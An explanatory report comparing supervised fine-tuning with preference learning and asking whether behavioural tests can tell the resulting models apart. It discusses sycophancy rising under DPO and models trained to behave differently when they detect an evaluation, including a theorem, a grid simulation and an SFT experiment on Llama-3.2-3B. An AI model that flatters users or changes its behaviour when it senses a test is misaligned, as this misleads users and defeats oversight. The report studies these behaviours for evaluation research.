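# Can behavioural evaluations tell apart models trained by different alignment processes?

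## Imitation, preference learning and what a behavioural test sees

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of text, then train it further to work as an assistant. This second phase is called post-training. Its two classic methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference learning, in which it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Most assistants are trained with both methods.

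The two methods give a model different information to learn from, so they may well produce different habits. Yet models trained differently can score about the same on the tests of chat quality that developers usually publish. They might still differ in ways those tests don't measure, such as honesty, how they handle unusual inputs, or sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. It is not obvious that a behavioural evaluation, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs and not its weights or internal activations, could detect such differences.

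### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it is surely Sydney. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, may not answer at all. It may well have learned that the answer is Canberra, but it has not been trained to reply to questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives a similar example in which a base model is asked for the capital of Italy. The model is apt to continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists.

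Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model the habit of answering questions. A person or another model writes a good reply to a question. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the reply might be "Canberra, although Sydney is the larger city." The developer then trains the model to assign that reply a high probability after that question. With enough such pairs, the model answers new questions too.

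Preference learning starts from two replies to the same question. If a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, one reply might give Canberra in a single line, while the other calls Sydney a very understandable guess and takes three paragraphs to get to Canberra. A human rater or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) marks one reply as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. If raters tend to prefer warm replies, or replies that agree about Sydney, the model learns to produce more of them.

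Many pipelines add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a question many times and a program checks each attempt against a known answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that a fixed rule replaces the learned model that scores answers in preference-based training. In the example, a reply earns the reward if it names Canberra but not if it names Sydney, whatever its tone. RLVR is not preference learning, because nobody compares two answers, but it often comes straight after preference learning and may alter its effects.

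Later training pipelines followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with rankings, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the final reinforcement learning. Present-day pipelines use larger datasets. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, trained an open base model using 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs, and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

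### The training objectives

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after question x. Write q(y | x) for the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. SFT minimises

SFT loss = − E[ log p(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the example pairs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum of penalties, one per token, each large where the model gave the example's next token a low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. A mediocre example pulls on the model in the same way as an excellent one.

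Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y), to the raters' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores: equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Developers then train the language model to

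maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where the answers y now come from the model itself. The KL term is a penalty for moving away from the reference. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), and the number β sets its price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text that raters saw, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

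This objective has an exact solution, which matters a good deal for any argument about what preference learning can do:

best p(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the plain Canberra reply 80% of the time and the flattering one 20%, and the reward model scores the flattering one a point higher. With β = 1, the flattering reply's share rises to 40%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 the model flatters almost every time. So a slight preference among raters can become the model's near-constant behaviour if the penalty is weak. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

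Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same formula backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, then one can read the reward off the model: it equals β · log( p / q ) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same question. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore drop the separate reward model and train directly on pairs, with y⁺ the preferred and y⁻ the rejected answer:

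DPO loss = − E[ log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against the reference model. A training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

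In theory, RLHF and DPO aim at the same model, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reaching it would take complete data and unlimited computation. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which the two methods can produce different models. There are three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though nobody rated the third answer, whereas the RLHF optimum never gives the third answer.

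### Bad answers and the model's own answers

Training methods differ in two practical ways that could plausibly show up in behaviour. Some also lower the probability of bad answers, and some train on text from the current model, called on-policy data, rather than on text from outside. Tajwar and colleagues classify methods by these two differences. PPO is the algorithm that InstructGPT used for RLHF. GRPO, common in RLVR, samples a group of answers to one question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

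| Method | Trains on the model's own fresh answers | Lowers the probability of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on example answers | no | no |
| DPO | no | yes |
| SFT repeated on the model's own best answers | yes | no |
| RLHF with PPO, RLVR with GRPO | yes | yes |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of that name, reports deliberately using bad answers in preference training. The method follows an earlier idea called delta learning, which holds that the contrast between the two answers in a pair matters more than the quality of either. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. More SFT, on answers from the larger model Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on those same answers, each paired with a much worse one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. The model could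 therefore still learn from the contrast when imitating the good answers no longer helped. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and knowledge, so the scores are little evidence about honesty or flattery.

The case for on-policy data is that it trains a model in the situations it will face in use. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) explains that under SFT the model always predicts the next token of someone else's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning corrects the model on text it has produced itself.

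*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated the two factors by comparing four methods on a set of science questions, one for each combination of the model's own or outside answers, with or without bad examples. At the same level of performance on the new task, both methods that used the model's own answers preserved its older skills better, and bad examples made little difference. This is compatible with the Olmo result, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured what a model forgets, while the Olmo developers measured what it gains. Using the model's own answers may not be enough if an earlier version of the model wrote them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT on a model's own answers still reduced performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain, probably because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers as the model changes.

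Outside text also has a style as well as content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simplified classification model, that copying a teacher's stylistic preferences can by itself make the student lose an earlier skill, even when all the teacher's answers are correct. In the same model, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not push the style in either direction.

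### Why pure cases are rare

Hardly any assistants are products of imitation alone or of preference learning alone. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. In the final stage, programs checked the mathematics and code, while an LLM judge scored open-ended chat. The developers also removed the KL penalty from that stage, so the exact solution given above does not describe its target. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight stages that begins with SFT and ends with RLHF. The stages and their order also vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, whose reinforcement learning came before its DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT.

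The SFT stage is seldom pure either, because other models write much of its data. Olmo 3's example answers came largely from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, which had all been through elaborate post-training. WildChat, another popular SFT dataset, consists of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on WildChat tend towards neutral answers on contested topics, and they suspect that the habit came from GPT-3.5. A model trained only by imitation may therefore pick up habits that other models acquired through preference learning, possibly including sycophancy.

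### What chat benchmarks measure

Most chat benchmarks compare two answers to see which is better. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers from two unnamed models. AlpacaEval reports how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, an LLM judge grades short conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued for using LLM judges, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites its main result, that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters agree with each other.

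However, the 2023 work found that judges favoured answers in a particular position, usually the first, and could be swayed by padding. Newer measurements of length bias disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost none. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a clear preference for longer answers in three judges and a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude. The two papers used different measures, so the safest reading is that length bias depends on the judge and the test. A different weakness is more worrying for the study of honesty. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

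Using AlpacaEval to assess preference learning is also somewhat circular, because the training optimises for roughly the kind of verdict that the benchmark counts. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 scored 21.8 on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval after SFT and 43.3 after DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled over the DPO stage, a change that the improved AlpacaEval score does not reveal.

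Chat benchmarks also consist mostly of in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that resemble those used in training. Inputs that don't are out-of-distribution (OOD). Ouyang and colleagues mainly tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But these customers' requests were similar to those in the training data. Questions about code and instructions in languages other than English were a better test of generalisation because they were very rare in the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT could often handle these too, though less reliably. A typical chat benchmark has few such inputs, and few users who push back for several turns or insist on something false.

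Finally, a score is an average, so two models can each win half of their comparisons but on entirely different prompts. Behavioural equivalence is a much stronger condition than an equal score. Two models are equivalent on a test if they produce the same distribution of outputs for every input in it. Equivalent models may still differ on inputs outside the test, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

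### Three separate questions

Whether the training method changes behaviour outside the training distribution is a causal question. To answer it, researchers have to start from one base model, use the same prompts and as much of the same data as possible, and vary only the method. Comparing two commercial assistants can't answer it, because they differ in much more than their training method. Formal results can help by showing what a method permits or rules out.

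A researcher doesn't need to know what caused a difference between models to show that a test detects it and ordinary benchmarks miss it. If two models tie on AlpacaEval but a test shows that one gives in to mistaken users twice as often, the test has detected such a difference, even if a single odd dataset caused it. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are useful here because a researcher can run the same test on the model before and after each stage.

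Inferring the training method from outputs alone is the most demanding task. It requires a behavioural trait that only one method produces and that persists across changes in base model, data and later training. An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that finding one may be hard. They trained one model by reinforcement learning, then used ordinary SFT to train another on its outputs. The second model matched the first's balance between learning the new skill and retaining old ones. An observer who treated that balance as a sign of reinforcement learning would have misidentified the second model's training method.

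## What theory says about models with equal scores

A short argument predicts results like the one Shenfeld and colleagues got from their copied model, at least for the prompts used for the copying. But other results show that the same preferences can lead to different models, and so can the same training procedure run twice with different random numbers.

### Copying a preference-trained model

Take a question with only two possible answers, an honest one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the honest answer with probability 0.7 and the flattering one with probability 0.3. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, and the KL penalty has β = 0.5. The exact solution for preference learning multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales:

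honest: 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.70

flattering: 0.3 × exp(2) ≈ 2.22

Dividing by the total, 2.92, gives 0.24 and 0.76. Preference learning has raised how often the model flatters from 30% to 76% of the time.

Now suppose a developer draws a huge number of answers from this model and uses them as SFT examples for a new one. About 76% of the examples flatter. If the student gives the honest answer with probability s, its average loss is

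loss(s) = − 0.24 log s − 0.76 log(1 − s)

This loss is lowest at s = 0.24, where it is 0.55. A student that still behaved like the reference model, with s = 0.7, would have a loss of 1.00. With any number of possible answers, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, because the SFT loss equals a constant plus the KL distance between teacher and student, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So a student with enough capacity, trained to the minimum, ends up with its teacher's distribution on this question, and a tester could not find out which of the two learned from preferences by asking it, however many times they did so.

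The argument assumes unlimited samples. This matters little for a question with two possible answers. With 100 samples, the share of flattering answers would typically differ from 76% by about four percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than half a point. But real answers are long texts, and any set of samples contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The student therefore has to generalise from the answers it was trained on to other possible answers, even for a prompt in the training data.

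Imitation can produce the same distribution of answers without a preference-trained teacher. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) and *DRIFT* (2026) connect reinforcement learning under a KL penalty to a weighted form of SFT, in which the examples come from the reference model and each counts in proportion to exp(reward/β). In the example above, 100 answers from the reference model include about 70 honest and 30 flattering ones. Counting each flattering answer 7.4 times gives 222 against 70, which is 76% again. The calculation is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from a program that checks answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective in practice, so real models may not reach the optimum exactly.

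Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that SFT on the answers raters preferred should in theory have the same optimum as RLHF. The running example suggests that this is only roughly true. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers from the reference model and, when only one flatters, choose it 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model implies for a score gap of 1. A model that imitates the preferred answers then flatters about 40% of the time, because that is the share of them that flatter. RLHF with β = 1, the setting of the paper's result, gives 54%. The paper's derivation makes the two agree by replacing the reference model with a stand-in that gives each of the two compared answers a probability of one half.

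Xiao and colleagues themselves expect the methods to differ in practice, where data and computation are limited. The direction of the KL distance then matters. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer in the data, so the model tends to spread its probability over all the answers there, including rare ones. RLHF measures the distance on the model's own answers, so a model can do well by giving only a few high-scoring answers. If this is right, preference-trained models should give less varied answers than SFT models.

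### Prompts outside the sample

The argument for equivalence applies only to prompts from which the developer drew examples. Suppose all the examples answer questions about geography, and a tester later asks for an opinion of the user's poem. The SFT loss contains no term for the poem, so a student that flatters poets 30% of the time and one that flatters them 76% of the time fit the geography data equally well. How often the trained student flatters poets depends on how the training generalises.

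Training sometimes generalises surprisingly far. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher model picked up the teacher's preference for a particular animal, an effect called subliminal learning. Their theory assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs then moves the student roughly towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

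Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters, mainly on open base models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs gave the student a stronger preference for the animal than any control student had, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of runs met this criterion, with a median gain of less than one point. So transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is far weaker without one. A preference for bears in a very small model is quite different from flattery in a large assistant, but the results make it plausible that a student copying a teacher from its own family would also learn how the teacher treats poets, while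 a student from another family mostly would not.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give teachers a preference, and varied where in each document the preference was stated. Teachers whose documents stated it at the start were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias. A test of the teachers' own preferences would have scored the two groups about equally and missed a difference in their outputs that affected other models.

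### The same preferences, different models

Whether two kinds of preference learning lead to the same model depends on how tightly the preference data constrain the model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, however few comparisons there are, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the reward model can express exactly the same scoring rules as the language model and training finds the true optimum. This result seems to contradict the three-answer example of Xu and colleagues, in which DPO, but not RLHF, could lead to an answer that nobody had rated.

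The loss formula helps to explain the conflict. Call the answers A, B and C, where A beat B and nobody rated C. The reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, so if the trained model gives them the probabilities a and b, then

DPO loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

C does not appear in the formula, so the loss does not keep it rare. RLHF keeps the probability of C at zero, as it was in the reference model. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every model RLHF can produce from a set of preferences also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the models that minimise it.

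However, the example depends on that exact zero. Suppose the reference model gave C a probability of 1%. A reward model fitted to the single comparison could give C any score, since no rater judged it, and if the score were high enough, the RLHF model would also produce C most of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore blame the narrow coverage of the data, which affects both methods. Where comparisons are missing, many models are equally good solutions, and the two methods may reach different ones even if they share the same full set of solutions. In a small synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some answers that the data did not cover. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers rare.

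Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-answer example assumes raters whose preferences never vary and a reward that can be wrong by any amount. They drop both assumptions and still find a gap. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any model might produce. RLHF needs this only for models within a limited KL distance of the reference, because it keeps sampling new answers and applying the KL penalty to them. The result shows that DPO can fail where RLHF would not, but it does not establish how often this happens.

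*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases of this in real language models, where DPO moved probability away from the preferred answers and towards answers with the opposite meaning. In training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests, this could make the model less safe. The failures arose when the two answers in a pair were very similar, and removing the most similar pairs prevented them.

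With complete data, a bad reference model harms DPO and RLHF equally. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever the reference model leans too strongly towards answers that raters dislike. If the reference model gives the better answer 1% of the time, with a score gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum gives it only 7% of the time. But if there are plenty of comparisons, and raters pick the better answer in 73% of them, the DPO loss is also lowest at 7%. The weakness that Yang and colleagues identify in DPO affects how training reaches that optimum. The training signal fades as the model improves on the reference, so training may stall while the model still favours the worse answer.

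RLHF often does better than DPO in practice, which is puzzling if their solutions coincide in theory. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. If so, a simple reward model is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the language models that are best for some simple reward. On this view, the training method matters because it selects among solutions that fit the preferences about equally well.

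### One score, many models

Even on a single question with a single objective, models with equal scores can behave differently unless the score is the highest possible. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) includes a lemma showing that, when a model's score is its average reward minus the KL penalty, its shortfall from the maximum is β times its KL distance from the optimal model. Only the optimal model therefore has the maximum score. Models that share a lower score are equally far from the optimal model but can differ from it in different ways.

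In the flattery example, only a model that flatters 76% of the time reaches the maximum score of 0.54. A model that flatters 50% of the time and one that flatters 96% of the time both score 0.46.

Most benchmark scores leave far more room than this. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, a standard model of an epidemic, early growth depends only on the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.5 a day and an infectious period of five days grows at 0.3 a day, as does one with a rate of 0.4 and a period of ten days. Early case counts cannot separate them, but at the peak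 about 23% of the population is infected with the first disease and 40% with the second. A program that fits the early counts could return either pair of values, depending on where its search began. With other pairs, D'Amour and colleagues obtained predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

Neural networks with nearly equal test scores can perform very differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On new examples from the training distribution, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited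 the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

The likely reason is that some runs relied more than others on a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. A model can do well on the training distribution this way, and the runs' scores on the ordinary test barely differed. Testing outside the training distribution was not enough to reveal the difference either, since the models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of questions in the out-of-distribution dataset. Only questions on which the shortcut fails separated them.

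D'Amour and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on a standard test can differ on other tests. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in random seed, the number that starts off the random choices in training. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. They also trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

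Any finite test adds noise to the scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the standard BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated variation in true error was only 0.21 points. For a larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was in true error. Noise of this size cannot explain a range of 66 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work on the 100 BERTs also found a difference in their weights, with those that relied on the shortcut and those that generalised well occupying separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

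These were classifiers with one correct label per input, and all the models in each group were trained by the same method, so the results are mainly a warning for comparisons between methods. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training objective rewards the wrong behaviour and every run shows the same defect. If raters consistently favour flattery, nearly every preference-trained model will probably flatter, whatever the seed. But if the preference data don't consistently favour or penalise it, some models will flatter and others won't, and someone comparing one SFT model with one preference-trained model could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the method. Training several models with each method, using different seeds, would guard against this.

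### What passing a finite test proves

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem about testing. In it, two models are behaviourally equivalent if whatever the tester records is equally probable under both. Equivalent models must therefore answer alike if the tester records full answers, but they may answer quite differently if the tester records only an average score.

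The theorem allows for evaluation awareness, which means that the model's output depends on a signal carrying information about whether it is being tested. The signal could be a standard safety instruction at the top of the conversation or the typical format of exam questions. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Santos-Grueiro separates incidental dependence, where a model has come to rely on a familiar format and does badly without it, from strategic dependence, where the model serves different goals in different settings, but the two can look the same during a test.

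There are three assumptions:

- The test observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The models are flexible enough to make their behaviour depend on signs of a test.
- Two models exist that behave identically in all the tested situations, given the signs present there, and differently somewhere else.

It follows that no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart better than guessing. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Every step has the same probability under both models, so every possible test result does too.

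Stated this way, the theorem can seem close to a tautology, because its third assumption already provides two models that the test cannot tell apart. It would hold even without evaluation awareness, since two models may differ on questions that nobody asked. Evaluation awareness adds a reason why more testing of the same kind may not help. If every test conversation contains the same sign that it is a test, a thousand more would still not test what the model does when that sign is absent.

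A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. Agents cross a grid containing fatal lava tiles, and in the test every bridge has visible guardrails. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second avoids it when guardrails are common and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. In a setting where guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48%.

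Santos-Grueiro used ordinary SFT to train a real language model, Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-3B, to output one harmless label when the context announced an evaluation and a different one when it announced normal use. The model gave the intended label every time on new prompts with the original announcements. With reworded announcements, it did so in only 16% of cases, mostly because it stopped producing labels at all.

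The experiment shows that such a model can exist and takes little effort to make. It does not show whether ordinary SFT or preference learning ever produces this kind of switch by itself, because the training examples explicitly demanded it. Santos-Grueiro therefore goes too far in offering the experiment as an answer to the objection that training favours simple behaviour and would not normally produce such a switch. A few paraphrases were also enough to disrupt the switch, so a slightly more varied test would have exposed this particular model.

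The paper also gives a more encouraging bound for testers. The less the signs reveal about whether a test is under way, the less a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Suppose an ideal guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell test conversations from real ones only 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Then no kind of response can be more than about ten percentage points more common in real use than in the test. Testers can therefore reduce the possible gap by making the test resemble ordinary use, even without looking inside the model.

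The theorem has a fairly narrow use in comparing training methods. It shows that two models with equal scores may still differ on other inputs. It gives no reason to think that SFT models and preference-trained models do differ, because it does not depend on how a model was trained, and the indistinguishable pair could both have been trained with SFT. Observed differences are still informative. If two models' test scores differ by more than chance can explain, the models are not equivalent, however they behave on untested inputs.

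## Controlled comparisons on chat and summarising tasks

The theory doesn't settle whether imitation and preference learning produce different behaviour in practice, so we need experiments. An early study of imitation, which had a different purpose, shows what goes wrong when the models compared also differ in other ways.

### Copying ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers to see whether a cheap copy could match the original. The main dataset consisted of about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, plus ChatGPT answers from two other collections. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as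 good as ChatGPT's or better.

On exam questions, programming problems and short factual questions, which have fixed correct answers, however, the copies did no better than plain LLaMA and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 10 afterwards. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation could raise scores when the training examples closely resembled the test. After training on 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, with ChatGPT's answers, the smaller model scored 22 and the larger 27.

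The copies had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 98% of that copy's answers to be authoritative in tone, the same share as for ChatGPT. One copy answered a technical question about learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual layout (an overview, a list of differences and a summary), but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings of the copies followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

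The result is strong evidence that chat ratings can miss a large difference in factual accuracy, but much weaker evidence that imitation caused the difference. ChatGPT had been through preference learning and the models trained to imitate it had not, but ChatGPT also started from a different and much stronger base model. Its lead on factual questions could come entirely from pretraining. Separating the two explanations would require training ChatGPT's own base model by imitation alone, which only OpenAI could do.

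Gudibande and colleagues mainly blame the base model. Scores improved steadily with larger LLaMA models but not with more imitation data. They expect that a developer with an equally good base model could easily reproduce another model's persona and behaviour.

The fall from 17 to 10 doesn't have this confound, because it compares the same LLaMA before and after training. But there was no preference-trained LLaMA for comparison, so the fall can't show that imitation is worse than preference learning in this respect. Some of the fall may also be due to format, because the test gives credit only for an exact match with a short answer, and the training data consisted of long, conversational answers.

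### Later copies of stronger models

Several papers from 2026 study a different kind of imitation called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and training then moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B. On tasks like those in the training data, the student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score. On other tasks, it scored 3.7% below its own starting score, although the teacher was better than the student at most of them. Similarly, the Olmo developers found in 2025 that more SFT on a larger model's answers lowered the average benchmark score.

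The distillation result also qualifies the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training a model on its own answers protects its older skills. The student trained on its own answers and still got somewhat worse at other tasks.

Other results are mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned only mathematics from a small specialist model. Its score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, while its score for following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9, a drop too small to mean much. A stronger teacher isn't always better. *SOD* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse under ordinary on-policy distillation with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Distillation during pretraining may help most on unfamiliar text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports gains of up to 8.9% in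 predicting out-of-distribution text, compared with at most 4.3% on text like the training data.

None of these papers repeats the 2023 experiment with crowd workers and current models, but they support its narrower lesson that a student can match its teacher almost perfectly on the kind of task it trained on and not on others. How far the student falls short on other tasks, if at all, seems to depend on the breadth of the data and the stage at which the imitation happens.

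### Holding the base model fixed

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, removed the base-model confound by building every model in their main experiments on LLaMA 7B. They compared three ways of producing an answer:

- SFT on example answers.
- RLHF with PPO, starting from the SFT model.
- Best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one.

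Best-of-16 is a useful addition because it uses human preferences without changing the model's weights. Any behaviour it shares with RLHF probably comes from the reward model, and any difference from something about the reinforcement learning.

The first task was summarising. The models trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The researchers tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles, which were outside the training distribution. A model's win rate is the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three had lower win rates on news, by fairly similar amounts.

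The second task was following instructions, using models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. The two out-of-distribution tests were AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from a variety of other datasets, and the harder Sequential Instructions, whose prompts request several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF outperformed best-of-16 and SFT on every instruction-following test. Compared with familiar prompts, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods on AlpacaEval, but much less for RLHF than for the others on Sequential Instructions.

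### Why scores and gaps disagree

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Suppose an SFT model wins 40% of its comparisons on familiar prompts and 25% on unfamiliar ones, while an RLHF model wins 55% and 40%. The RLHF model is better on both kinds of prompt, but it is no more robust to the change because both models have a gap of 15 percentage points.

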